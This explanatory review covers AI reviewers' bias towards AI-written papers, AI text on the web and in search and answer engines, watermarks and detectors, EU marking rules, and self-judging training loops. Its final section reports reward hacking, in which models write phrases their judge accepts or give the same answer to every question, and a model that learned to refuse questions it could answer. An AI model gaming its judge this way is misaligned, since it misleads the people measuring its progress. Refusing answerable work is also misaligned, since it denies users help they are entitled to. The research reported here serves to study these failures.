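All three reviewers favoured the AI-written papers. The score gaps were small, at 0.14 to 0.33 points, but acceptance rates differed by 9 to 24 percentage points, so many papers must have been close to the threshold. If the reviewers mainly favoured the style of their own model family, DeepSeek-V4-Pro should have had the largest gap, because earlier DeepSeek models wrote the papers. Its gap was about half that of GPT-5.5. This suggests a preference shared across models rather than self-preference, although DeepSeek's style may have changed between versions.

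To check whether the AI papers were better, Li and colleagues had 13 people with graduate training compare 15 pairs without knowing who had written them. In 30 judgements, they preferred the human paper 17 times and the AI paper 10 times. But the researchers had picked the 15 pairs in which the reviewer's scores most favoured the AI paper. Any reviewer makes random errors, and these pairs are likely to include the largest errors in the AI papers' favour, so people would disagree with many of the scores even if the reviewer had no bias. A random sample of pairs would have been much more informative.

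Li and colleagues link the gap to style and topic. The AI-written papers were shorter and used harder words and a more varied vocabulary, though shorter texts tend to repeat fewer words. The AI reviewers also scored papers about the failures and risks of AI 0.31 to 0.48 points lower than papers on new methods with the same human score. AI-written papers kept a positive tone even when they discussed such problems, which may have protected them from lower scores.

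### Polish or the reviewer's own style

Rewriting a paper without changing its findings is a more direct test of style. Li and colleagues found that the average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94 when a model polished 40% of the text of human papers. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, call this "paper laundering". They gave a model a paper and its AI review and asked for a rewrite, which raised AI reviewers' scores by 0.45 points. Since the model had seen the review, some of the gain may come from addressing its criticisms. *Review Arcade* (2026) reports a more limited effect, with superficial edits raising the overall score for 36% of papers.

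These experiments show that AI reviewers reward presentation, which is partly legitimate because ICLR's review form includes a score for it. They don't show whether the reviewers favour clear writing in general, AI prose, or their own prose. To distinguish these, researchers would need several models and a human editor to rewrite the same papers, and several models to review every version. A reviewer that rewards clarity alone would score the human editor's version as high as an equally clear AI version. One that favours AI prose would score the AI versions higher, whichever model wrote them, and one with self-preference would raise its scores most for its own rewrites.

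### What happened at real conferences

At real conferences, people often use AI to help with a paper or a review. Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, studied more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from ICLR and two other large machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. They estimated the share of AI text from word frequencies and counted a document as AI-assisted if the share exceeded 15%. These are the average ratings at ICLR in 2024 and 2025:

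| | Human review | AI-assisted review | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human paper | 5.12 | 5.37 | 0.25 |
| AI-assisted paper | 4.15 | 4.78 | 0.63 |

Scores were higher in AI-assisted reviews for both groups of papers, but the difference was 0.38 points larger for AI-assisted papers. Most of this gap disappeared when Sharma and colleagues compared reviews of the same paper, which suggests that most of it was not favouritism. Among 10,945 papers with both kinds of review, the gap was 0.096 points, which could be due to chance (p = 0.058). They also found no significant gap among accepted papers at any of the three conferences.

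Their explanation is that AI-assisted reviews are lenient towards weak papers in general, and more of the AI-assisted papers were weak. The same happened when GPT-4o wrote whole reviews. It rated almost everything 6 or 7. The excess was 0.63 points in a sample of all ICLR 2025 submissions, but between −0.04 and 0.03 among accepted papers at the three conferences. A grader that gives every paper 6.5 adds 1.5 points to a group that people rate at 5 and 2.5 points to a group they rate at 4, so it seems to favour the weaker group even if authorship doesn't affect its scores.

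The study doesn't rule out a small bias. One analysis found an excess of about 0.5 points for papers of middling quality, whose acceptance is least certain. The comparison within papers didn't confirm this, but it included only 131 AI-assisted papers in that range.

The result is also compatible with that of Li and colleagues. Leniency towards weak papers can narrow the gap between two groups but can't make the weaker one score higher, and in the simulation the AI papers did score higher. Those papers were also entirely AI-written, while most AI-assisted papers at a conference probably contain a good deal of human writing.

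Newer models still inflate scores. Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, had three models review 50 papers submitted to ICLR 2026. Human reviewers gave these papers 4.3 on average, GPT-5 gave them 6.8, and Llama 4 Scout and a Qwen3 model gave them 7.9. GPT-5's scores still correlated with the human averages (0.62), while the other two models' scores showed no significant correlation. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) tested three AI reviewers on 300 papers. They scored accepted papers above rejected ones but, unlike human reviewers, did not score papers chosen for talks above those chosen for posters.

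### How much reviewing is AI-written, and the rules

Pangram, a company that sells a detector of AI text, classified 15,899 reviews for ICLR 2026, or 21%, as fully AI-written and found some AI involvement in more than half. In a test on reviews from 2022, its detector didn't label any fully human review as fully AI-written. For ICLR 2025, Sharma and colleagues found substantial AI text in 27% of reviews and 3% of papers. The two methods count different things, so the figures don't show a trend. AI text was even more common, at up to 49%, in the summaries in which senior reviewers recommend a decision. Given the same reviewer scores, AI-assisted summaries recommended acceptance more often than human ones.

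Conferences have responded differently. ICLR 2026 allowed authors and reviewers to use AI if they disclosed it and took responsibility for what it wrote. According to Baumann and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025 prohibited AI for the core tasks of reviewing. AAAI 2026 gave every paper in its main track one clearly labelled AI review alongside the human ones. Participants rated the AI reviews higher than the human ones on six of nine qualities, including finding technical errors, but also found them more likely to make technical errors and dwell on minor points.

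In May 2026, Fichtl and colleagues surveyed the rules for reviewers at 63 AI conferences and 48 medical journals. About half of the conferences allowed some AI use, 21% prohibited it and 27% had no policy. The journals were stricter, with 58% prohibiting AI use. Of the 18 journals that allowed some use, 15 banned reviewers from uploading the manuscript. Such a ban protects confidentiality and also prevents a chatbot from scoring the paper.

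ICML 2026 let authors choose between reviewers who could use AI to understand papers and polish their reviews, and reviewers who couldn't use it at all. To enforce the ban, the conference watermarked the PDFs it sent out. Baumann and colleagues report that the conference found violations in about 1% of all reviews and, as a result, rejected 497 papers (about 2% of submissions). Sharma and colleagues warn that this kind of matching could amplify any bias towards AI-written papers, because it pairs authors who accept AI with reviewers who use it.

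## Search results on a web filled with AI text

Search engines have to rank whatever people publish, because nobody restricts AI use across the web the way a conference can for its authors and reviewers. Many retrievers slightly favour AI-written documents. The effect on what people read depends partly on how many AI-written pages compete for the top results.

### What the estimates count

In 2022, Europol forecast that AI would generate 90% of online content by 2026, according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025). The real share is much lower, but recent estimates disagree, mostly because they count different things.

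*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* sampled 5.1 million pages in all languages from Common Crawl's snapshots since 2019, counting only pages with at least 500 characters of main text. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, sampled 490,000 English pages from the same archive. Both samples mix old and new pages. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) looked only at new English pages, using the Internet Archive's oldest copy of each one.

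The search-marketing firms Graphite and Ahrefs have also published figures. Graphite's figures cover new English articles, according to Search Engine Journal, and Ahrefs' *AI Overviews Cite AI-Generated Content More Than Human Writing* gives results for 900,000 new pages.

| Source | Pages counted | Share with AI text |
|---|---|---|
| *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* | All languages, August 2026 | 23.6% |
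| *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* | English only, August 2026 | 32.8% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English, July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English, dated after ChatGPT's release, July 2026 | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English pages, first half of 2025 | 35% |
| Graphite | New English articles, first quarter of 2026 | 49.9% (mainly AI-written) |
| Ahrefs | New pages | 2.5% (all AI) or 74.2% (any AI) |

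The gap between 32.8% and 10% is the hardest to explain, because both teams used the same archive and the same detector, an open model from Pangram. Part of the gap arises because the academics left out short pages and text such as menus. They calculate that the detector would flag roughly 13% to 19% of English pages if they included both. That is still above 10%, so the teams' different cut-offs for calling a page AI-written probably matter too.

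The two figures of 35% match partly by chance. One covers every dated page published since November 2022 and still online in July 2026, and the other covers pages that were new in early 2025. Only 10% to 15% of pages have a publication date, according to the Pew Research Center's methodology, and those pages may not be typical.

Most of the new pages Ahrefs studied mixed human and AI text, so the AI share is either tiny or very large, depending on whether those pages count as AI text. The academic estimates deserve more weight than the firms' figures because the firms sell services to people who want their pages to rank well. But the academic teams and Pew all relied on Pangram's detectors, so their results could have the same errors.

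### How false positives distort a low share

A detector makes two kinds of mistake. It misses some AI text, and it wrongly flags some human text. The share of pages it flags is therefore

flagged share = sensitivity × true share + false-positive rate × (1 − true share)

where sensitivity is the proportion of AI text that the detector catches. The academic team measured a sensitivity of 72% for Pangram's open model on one set of fully AI-written English texts, and a false-positive rate of 4.5% on English web pages from before 2022. With these rates, a web without any AI text would seem to be 4.5% AI-written. If the true share were 2%, the detector would flag 0.72 × 2% + 0.045 × 98% = 5.9% of pages, and three quarters of those would be human-written. At a true share of about 14%, the two kinds of mistake cancel out. At 25%, the detector would flag only 21%, because it now misses more AI pages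 than it wrongly adds.

Benchmarks can badly understate a detector's false-positive rate. A detector set to flag 1% of human texts in a benchmark flagged 4.5% of old English pages and 28.5% of old pages that mixed English with another language. The false positives clustered on particular sites, which suggests that page templates were setting off the detector.

To correct for both mistakes, the team in effect solved the equation for the true share, using separate error rates for different kinds of pages and a second detector for pages containing English. The estimate stayed between 22.3% and 24.2% in every version of the model that let the error rates change once after 2021 and the AI share vary over time. But when the researchers let the false-positive rate drift gradually in a small pilot, the estimate fell to between 9% and 22%. A rise in flagged pages can come from more AI text or more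 detector errors, and the data can't fully separate the two. The figure of about a quarter therefore depends on assuming that the detectors' error rates changed only once.

AI text is also unevenly spread. It appeared on 27.5% of pages on the least-linked sites but 11.6% of pages on the most-linked ones. The share was 29.5% on .com domains and about 6% on .gov and .edu domains. A search engine that favours well-linked sites would therefore show a smaller share of AI text than the web as a whole, unless something else about the AI pages raised their ranking.

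### AI pages competing for the top ten

Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), researchers at the South Korean search company Naver, simulated what happens to search results as the share of AI pages grows. Their paper, *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, describes "retrieval collapse" as a decline in two stages. In the first, called dominance, well-made AI pages take over the top results and the variety of sources shrinks. In the second, called pollution, poor or deliberately false pages also get into the results.

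One experiment used 1,000 questions with known answers from MS MARCO and ten pages for each, collected using Google. These pages were counted as free of AI text, though results from today's web probably include some. Each of 20 rounds added one AI article per question, raising the AI share of the pool from 0% to 67%. In each round, either BM25 or GPT-5-nano ranked the pages. GPT-5-nano then answered the question from the top ten, and GPT-5-mini checked the answer.

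For the optimised pool, GPT-5-nano played a search-optimisation specialist. It merged random combinations of the original pages into new articles and worked in their rare keywords. The table shows the AI share of the top ten and of the sources cited in the answer, and how often the answer was right, all in per cent:

| AI share of pool | BM25: top ten | BM25: cited | BM25: right | GPT-5-nano: top ten | GPT-5-nano: cited | GPT-5-nano: right |
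|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 68.2 | 0 | 0 | 68.4 |
| 33 | 42.9 | 56.1 | 69.5 | 45.1 | 52.7 | 70.2 |
| 50 | 68.1 | 76.8 | 69.1 | 76.0 | 78.5 | 70.9 |
| 67 | 81.0 | 87.0 | 67.7 | 80.0 | 81.7 | 70.2 |

AI articles were always over-represented in the results. When they made up 33% of the pool, the effect was stronger than it looks, because there were only five AI articles per question. Those five could fill at most half of the top ten, and both rankers came close to that maximum.

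In the experiments of Dai and colleagues, BM25 favoured human text or showed no preference. It probably behaved differently here because the AI articles were full of the rare words it rewards. They were also more likely to give the right answer (67% did, compared with 52% of the original pages). The experiment therefore shows that optimised articles can crowd out ordinary pages, but not that the rankers favoured articles because AI wrote them. People who followed the same instructions might have had similar success.

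Family preference may also have affected the results. GPT-5-nano wrote the articles, ranked them and answered the questions, and a larger model from the same family marked the answers. Yu and colleagues chose a stronger model as the judge to reduce the risk of self-preference, but they didn't use one from another developer.

### Why accuracy can hold up while variety shrinks

The answers stayed about as accurate as before even when four fifths of the results were AI-written. This isn't surprising, because the AI-written articles repeated facts from the original pages and were more likely to contain the answer. If the articles in the top ten were typical of their pool, the share of results with the right answer rose from 52% to about 64%. The answers hardly improved, perhaps because the model needs only one good page and can also use what it learned in training.

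Accuracy on questions with one agreed answer is a poor measure of how varied search results are. Suppose three independent pages each have a 70% chance of being right. A reader who goes with the majority is right 78% of the time. If two of the pages are AI rewrites of the third, all three agree, but the reader is right only 70% of the time. The agreement looks like confirmation, but it comes from a single source, and if that source is wrong, nothing in the results contradicts it.

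Yu and colleagues inferred a loss of variety from the share of AI articles, without counting the distinct claims or viewpoints in the results. Each AI article merged several pages, so ten of them might preserve more of the original information than that share suggests.

Dolezal and colleagues used embeddings to compare the meaning of web pages and found that AI-written pages were 33% more similar to each other than human-written ones. But both groups were very varied, with an average similarity of 0.07 for AI pages and 0.05 for human pages, where 1 would mean the same content. The researchers also had people check factual claims from the pages, and months with more AI text didn't have a significantly higher error rate. They had only 33 months of data, so they could have missed a modest decline in accuracy.

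### False pages in the results

The second pool in the Naver study simulated an attack. A model wrote clickbait articles without seeing the original pages, then replaced names and facts with plausible but wrong ones. When these articles made up a third of the pool, they filled 14% of BM25's top ten. Their share peaked at 24% when they made up half of the pool and fell to 19% by the end. With GPT-5-nano as the ranker, their share never exceeded 0.1%.

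The 19% counts every article from this pool, but the judge still found the right answer in 38% of the pool's articles. If the articles that reached the top ten were typical, about 12% of BM25's final results were both adversarial and wrong.

The model that wrote the answers almost never cited the adversarial articles, even when BM25 retrieved them, and they made up at most 0.5% of its citations. Accuracy with BM25 fell from 68.2% to 65.6%, which Yu and colleagues see as evidence of harm. But with GPT-5-nano as the ranker, accuracy varied between 66.6% and 69.0%, although its results contained almost no adversarial articles. Accuracy can therefore change by about two points without any attack, and the drop with BM25 is only slightly larger.

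GPT-5-nano's success as a ranker also depended on the setup. Every question had ten original pages, enough to fill the top ten, so the ranker only had to place them above the false ones. On a subject that few reliable sites cover, there might not be enough good pages to keep the false ones out of the top ten. Yu and colleagues also point out that running a language model on every page would be expensive. A search engine could, however, use it only as a re-ranker.

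The researchers tested the two pools separately, so the study doesn't show that dominance leads to pollution. It also has no real feedback loop, because GPT-5-nano wrote every optimised article from the original pages, not from earlier AI articles. Yu and colleagues mention *Spiral of Silence* (2024), by Chen and others, as a study of such loops in question answering.

If AI writers always worked from search results that were 80% AI-written, then 80% of the material in a new article would already have passed through a model at least once, 64% at least twice, and 51% at least three times. Each pass can drop a detail or add an error, and later articles may repeat the omission or the error. In practice, this feedback loop would be weaker as long as people keep publishing new facts and search engines keep finding them.

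### AI pages behind AI answers

Commercial answer engines, which search the web and write a reply with citations, already rely on some AI-written pages. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. The engines cited 26,266 different sources, and the researchers could extract the text of 19,154. Pangram's detector classified about 16% of these as AI-generated.

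The detector flagged 27.8% of the sources Copilot cited as AI-generated, 14.7% of Gemini's, 9.4% of Perplexity's and 7.3% of ChatGPT's. These figures are probably too low, because the researchers describe them as shares of all the sources an engine cited, including those they couldn't read. In a test, the detector also missed 31% of 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified as AI-generated, though it flagged none of 200 human texts. If it missed the same proportion of AI-generated pages among the cited sources, the overall share would rise from 16% to about 23% (16% / 0.69).

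That is close to the AI share of the web as a whole, so the audit doesn't show that answer engines favour AI pages. The 25 most-cited sites, which include Wikipedia and several government sites, received 24% of all citations but accounted for 3% of the AI-generated sources. The other 97% came from more than 1,700 less-cited sites. This fits the finding that AI text is most common on poorly linked sites.

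To detect a preference, researchers have to compare the pages an engine cites with those it could have cited. *Auditing Citation Behavior in AI-Generated Search Summaries*, by Kakimov, Tan and colleagues, makes this comparison for Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries shown with its search results. On topics where bad information can harm people's health or finances, the summaries cited AI-generated documents more often than human ones, even after the researchers accounted for search rank. Most of the difference came from cited pages that weren't among the retrieved results, so a biased ranking of those results can't be the main cause.

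Ahrefs reports a much larger difference. It classified only 8.6% of the pages cited in AI Overviews as purely human, compared with 25.8% of new pages on the web. One would expect the human share to be higher among cited pages, since some of them are old. But Ahrefs counts a page as mixed if as little as 1% of it seems AI-written, so occasional detector errors will cause many long human-written pages to be counted as mixed. Only about 36% of the cited pages were more than 40% AI-written.

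Avoiding AI-written sources wouldn't guarantee accurate answers. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, broke Google's AI summaries into 98,020 claims and found that the cited pages didn't support 11% of them. A summary's faithfulness to its sources had little to do with the quality of those sources.

### Watermarks, provenance records and detectors

To limit or label AI pages, a search engine would first have to identify them. One way is to look for a watermark, a statistical pattern that a model leaves in its text. In a 2023 design by Kirchenbauer and others, the program uses the preceding word to divide the vocabulary at random into a favoured and an unfavoured list, then makes the favoured words slightly more likely. Readers don't notice, but anyone who knows the rule can detect the pattern by counting the favoured words.

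Suppose each list holds half of the vocabulary. A human text of 200 words should then contain about 100 favoured words, with a standard deviation of 7. A watermarked text might contain 150, which is seven standard deviations above the average and would almost never happen by chance. If someone paraphrases the text and replaces 80% of the words, the expected count falls to 40 × 0.75 + 160 × 0.5 = 110. About one human text in twelve would have at least that many. Paraphrasing weakens the watermark more than this calculation shows, because replacing a word also changes the lists for the next word. People can also avoid the watermark by using an openly downloadable model without one. Dolezal and colleagues call text watermarks easy to circumvent.

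A provenance record is a signed statement of where a file came from. It works for a file that stays intact, but text rarely does. If someone copies the words into a new page, the record isn't copied with them, and a paraphrase is a new text without a record. A missing record therefore doesn't show whether a person or an AI wrote the text. Dolezal and colleagues suggest using such records to verify human rather than AI origin, so that authors have a reason to keep them. But a signature can only confirm who published a text, and that person may have copied it from a chatbot.

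Detectors don't need the writer's cooperation, and they are more likely than watermarks to work after an AI paraphrase, because the new text is still AI-written. Detectors that look for predictable wording are easier to fool, since a paraphraser can choose less likely words. They may also miss text that people and AI wrote together. In the benchmarks for *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, the predictability-based detector Binoculars flagged only 34% of co-written texts, while Pangram's open model flagged 94%. On some kinds of web pages, Binoculars did no better than chance. These weaknesses are a problem for Yu and colleagues' proposal that search engines screen pages before indexing them with lightweight "perplexity filters", which also rely on predictability.

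Where AI text is rare, even a fairly accurate detector is a poor basis for penalising individual pages. The estimated AI share on .gov domains is 5.8%, and Pangram's open model wrongly flagged 3.4% of old English-language pages. If the model catches 72% of AI text, about 43% of the government pages it flags would be human-written. Mistakes can also hurt individual writers. In October 2026, the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a journalist reported that a detector had flagged nearly all of it. The author denies using AI.

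### The EU's duty to mark AI output

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide systems for generating text, images, audio or video to mark the output as artificial in a machine-readable format. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), this duty took effect on 2 August 2026 for systems launched on or after that date. Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply.

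Those who use AI to make deepfakes, or to write text on matters of public interest, must also disclose this clearly. Net Influencer's *The EU AI Act and the Creator Economy* reports that they had no extra time to comply, and that a lighter version of the duty applies to satire, fiction and art. The Act exempts tools that only assist with standard editing from the marking duty. It also waives the disclosure duty for public-interest text if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

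These rules leave a lot of AI text on the web unmarked. Content already in circulation before 2 August needs no mark, though the European Commission recommends adding one where technically feasible, according to the law firm Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The editing exemption may cover some of the mixed pages common in Ahrefs' data. Paraphrasing a text can also remove its mark. Article 50's duties fall on those who provide or use AI systems, so they don't cover how search engines treat the marks that survive.

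## Models trained on their own judgements

Developers train models on the answers that judges rank highest, so a judge can affect later models without any text passing through the web. Developers can then repeat the writing, judging and training with the new model.

The candidate answers usually all come from the model in training, so the judge can't favour one author over another. It can still overrate some of that model's habits, such as a confident tone or familiar phrasing. Even a slight bias towards these habits may make them more common with each training cycle.

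### AI feedback in place of human raters

Developers originally relied on human raters to compare pairs of answers. A separate reward model learned to predict the raters' choices, and its scores guided the language model's training. AI feedback replaces the human raters with a language model. A review, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), names Anthropic's 2022 Constitutional AI as an influential early example. One of the key questions it lists is how the AI judge's bias affects later learning.

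Early results were good. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) trained one version of a small Google model on human feedback and another on AI feedback, then had people compare each with the starting model. For summaries, people preferred the version trained on AI feedback 71% of the time and the version trained on human feedback 73% of the time. For helpful conversation, the figures were 63% and 64%. When people compared the two trained versions directly, they had no clear preference. On a test of harmlessness, people rated 88% of answers harmless after AI feedback, 76% after human feedback and 64% for the starting model.

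Most of these verdicts came from a much larger model than the one in training. But for helpful conversation, the starting model also served as the judge, and people still preferred the trained version 66% of the time. The judge stayed fixed, so the experiment can't show what happens when the judge changes too.

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) let the judge change during training. They first fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of grading. In each round, the model wrote four answers to each new prompt and scored every answer three times on a scale from 0 to 5. Training then raised the probability of the answer with the highest average score relative to the one with the lowest. The resulting model wrote and judged the answers for the next round.

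| | Before self-judged training | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, judged by GPT-4 | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Agreement with human rankings when judging | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Accuracy on school maths problems | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |
| Answer length, compared with the start | 1 | 1.4 | 2.3 |

The model became a slightly better judge, but its maths didn't improve. The win rate is harder to interpret because GPT-4 may favour the same kinds of answers as the judge, and the answers more than doubled in length. Human raters compared answers to 50 prompts without knowing which model had written them and found the same order of improvement, but the raters were the researchers themselves.

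The grading instructions also rewarded the style of a chatbot, giving the fourth of five points to an answer "clearly written from an AI Assistant's perspective". The experiment therefore can't show whether the judge would have favoured that style without them.

### An illustration of how a small preference grows

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a model writes in two equally good styles, and the judge picks its own style in 55% of the pairs that contain one answer in each. Let p be the share of answers in the judge's style. If the model writes two answers to each prompt, both are in that style with probability p², and the pair is mixed with probability 2p(1 − p). The share among the picked answers is

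new share = p² + 0.55 × 2p(1 − p) = p + 0.1p(1 − p)

If training makes the model copy the picked answers exactly, this becomes its new share. A share of 50% rises to 52.5% after one round, 73% after ten and 89% after twenty. Every verdict could look fair, and since the styles are equally good, a quality test would show no change.

The 5-point preference is within the 3.4 to 8.4 point range that Awuni and colleagues found for model families, although their judges compared answers from different models. The speed of the drift depends on the other assumptions. If training moved the model only halfway towards the picked answers, the drift would take about twice as long. If the judge also learned from the picks and its preference for its own style grew, the drift would speed up.

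If a second, neutral judge made half of the picks, the drift would slow, and the favoured style's share would reach about 62% after ten rounds. A second judge with an equally strong preference for the other style would cancel the drift. If a tenth of each round's training text came from outside sources, with both styles in equal numbers, the favoured style's share would level off at about 69%.

Training on questions with checkable answers would stop this particular drift. Two correct answers earn the same reward whatever their style, so a style gains only if it leads to more correct answers.

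### Repeated revision without training

A model's scores for its own work can become less accurate even if nobody retrains it. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had six models translate sentences into English, list the errors in their own translations and revise them up to ten times. A revision replaced the previous version only if the model gave it a better score. Scores ran from −25 to 0, where 0 meant no errors.

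A human rater assessed 50 of each model's translations from Yoruba before and after the ten revisions. On average, all three models overrated their own work, and the gap grew after they revised it. GPT-4 overrated its translations by 8.1 points at the start and 14.6 at the end, Gemini by 9.6 and then 17.6, and GPT-3.5 by 19.6 and then 21.9. The translations became more fluent but not more accurate. In one, about diabetic mice, GPT-4 raised its own score from −11 to 0 over two revisions, while the human score was −11 before and after.

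Part of this growth would occur even with a fair judge. Suppose a judge's scores are wrong by 2 points, too high or too low with equal probability, and it picks the top-scoring of four equally good answers. The probability that at least one score is 2 points too high is 15/16, so the judge overrates its pick by 1.75 points on average. Keeping only the revisions that score better also favours answers the judge has overrated. Selection would also produce another result from Xu and colleagues, who found that overrating grew when open models chose from more candidates.

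Selection can't explain another of their results. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini paraphrase another system's translations without trying to improve them. GPT-4 and Gemini had underrated the original translations. The paraphrases were worse than the originals, but all three models rated them more generously relative to their quality. This suggests that the models also favour their own phrasing.

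Outside feedback largely solved the problem. When a program with access to the correct translation pointed out the errors, the models' translations improved steadily. Such a program isn't available for new text, so the result shows the value of accurate feedback more than it offers a practical remedy.

### Judges and the models they helped to train

A judge's preferences can also pass to another model through training data. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They trained separate copies of two smaller models, the "students", on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the students against each other.

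The leakage score measures how much more often a judge picks its own student than another judge picks that same student. If GPT-4o picks its student over Gemini's 60% of the time and Gemini picks GPT-4o's student 40% of the time, the average is 50%. GPT-4o's rate is 20% above that average, and so is Gemini's rate for its own student, which gives a score of 20%. Because both judges compare the same students, differences in the students' quality largely cancel out.

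For GPT-4o and Gemini, the score was 24% with one type of student and 28% with the other. For Llama and Gemini, it was 16% and 22%, but for GPT-4o and Llama it was close to zero. Both large effects involve Gemini, so its preferences may differ from those of GPT-4o and Llama, which may be too similar to each other for their students to benefit.

The judges identified their own students' answers about as well as guessing, or worse. A small classifier trained for the task was right 82% of the time, so the answers carried traces of the teacher. Familiarity therefore seems to explain the bias better than recognition does. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%.

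The researchers also varied the link between the judge and the student, using GPT-4o and Gemini and one type of student:

| Source of the student's training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The judge wrote the answers | 23.6% |
| A model trained on the judge's answers wrote them | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| A close sibling of the judge wrote them | 8.9% |
| A more distant relative of the judge wrote them | 2.8% |
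| The judge only chose between two existing answers | 5.2% |

The last row is the closest to the self-judging loop. Training on a model's choices passed on much less of the judge's preferences than training on its writing did, and the effect was only 2.7% on one of the two benchmarks. But the experiment included only one round of training, and the illustration shows how a small preference could build up over many. Developers who train on one model's choices and then measure the result with the same model can also be misled about their progress, because part of the apparent improvement may be a closer match to the judge's preferences.

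### Self-training on problems with known answers

The loop is easiest to follow in maths because researchers can let a model reward itself without showing it the correct answers, then use those answers to measure its progress.

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, had a small Qwen model solve school maths problems and then asked it whether each answer was correct. The more probability it gave to "Yes", the higher the reward. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost exactly as it did when a program checked the answers. This is a real success because the gain was measured in correct answers rather than by another model's opinion.

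With much longer training, the reward kept rising but accuracy collapsed. The model had learned to write phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer", and the judge accepted them. In a shorter comparison, a fixed copy of the model worked about as well as a judge that changed with it, so the judge doesn't have to change to get good results. Accuracy also slipped after a peak with two fixed judges from other model families, so using a different judge doesn't solve the problem if the model can learn that judge's weaknesses too.

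Majority voting has produced similar results. The model answers a question many times and rewards the answers that match the most common one. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, used this method on a Qwen model built for maths and roughly doubled its accuracy on new problems. On two training sets, the method worked about as well as training with the correct answers. On a third, harder set, performance peaked at 75% of the level reached by training with correct answers, then collapsed. The researchers needed only a small set of problems with known answers to tell when to stop training.

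A model can maximise agreement among its attempts by giving the same answer to every question. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a model that correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to an unrelated physics question. All its attempts agreed, so it received the full reward.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, explain the pattern mathematically. If p is the probability of the majority answer, each update moves the model towards

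new p = kp / (kp + 1 − p)

where k is greater than 1 and depends on how far the training may move the model. With k = 2, a probability of 60% would rise to 75% and then 86%, if the model moved the whole way each time. The odds of the majority answer double with each update, whether or not it is right. In the illustration with two styles, the odds of the judge's style rise by about a tenth per round.

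The same rule explains both the early gains and the later failure. If the model's favourite answer is usually right, making the model more certain of it improves accuracy. In a test with a similar reward for confidence on 25 single problems, training changed whether the model's main answer was right in only three cases. In the other 22, it made the model more certain of the answer it already preferred. Nearly all the settings that He and colleagues tried on a large collection of problems eventually led to a decline, and even the most stable lasted only about 1,000 steps.

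The model didn't collapse within 600 steps when it trained on 128 problems or fewer, but it did with 512 or more. Even training on 32 problems for which the majority answer was almost always wrong improved its results on other maths tests. The researchers suggest that so few problems change the model only locally.

Self-judging also worked better on a number puzzle in which the model had to combine given numbers to reach a target. Solutions are hard to find but can be checked with simple arithmetic. One small model's accuracy rose from just above 60% to over 80%, without the collapse seen with majority voting. An untuned version of the same model succeeded with only one of two checking prompts, so even an easy check depends on how well the judge follows instructions.

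Models have also improved by judging their own work on tasks where answers are harder to check. In *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (2025), a model graded its own answers against written criteria and outperformed the baseline. *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (2026) reports steady gains when a model rewarded its reasoning using criteria it had written itself. Random scores produced no gains, so the criteria must have contained useful information.

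The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) concludes that the training process can make a model worse even when the reward is sound, so a collapse is not always evidence of a biased judge. In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026), a model's success rate on programming problems rose from 25% to 81% in 50 steps, then fell almost to zero by step 200.

### Panels, known answers and outside checks

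Adding more judges has had mixed results. Rentschler and Roberts averaged the verdicts of the model being trained and three other models, but accuracy still collapsed because the model learned to use phrases that most of the judges accepted. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) reports that when a judge rated correct answers of a certain kind as doubtful, the model trained with it learned to refuse such questions, even though it could have answered them correctly. Using a panel of judges didn't prevent this if they shared this bias.

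Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, had more success by training several models together and pooling their answers. They first showed that a model rewarding itself tends to over-reward confident mistakes, and that over-rewarding does more harm than under-rewarding. With pooled rewards, the results were within 3.6% of training with correct answers and 6.2% better than the best single-model method. One likely reason for the difference from Rentschler and Roberts is that these models voted on final answers, so a persuasive phrase had no effect on the reward.

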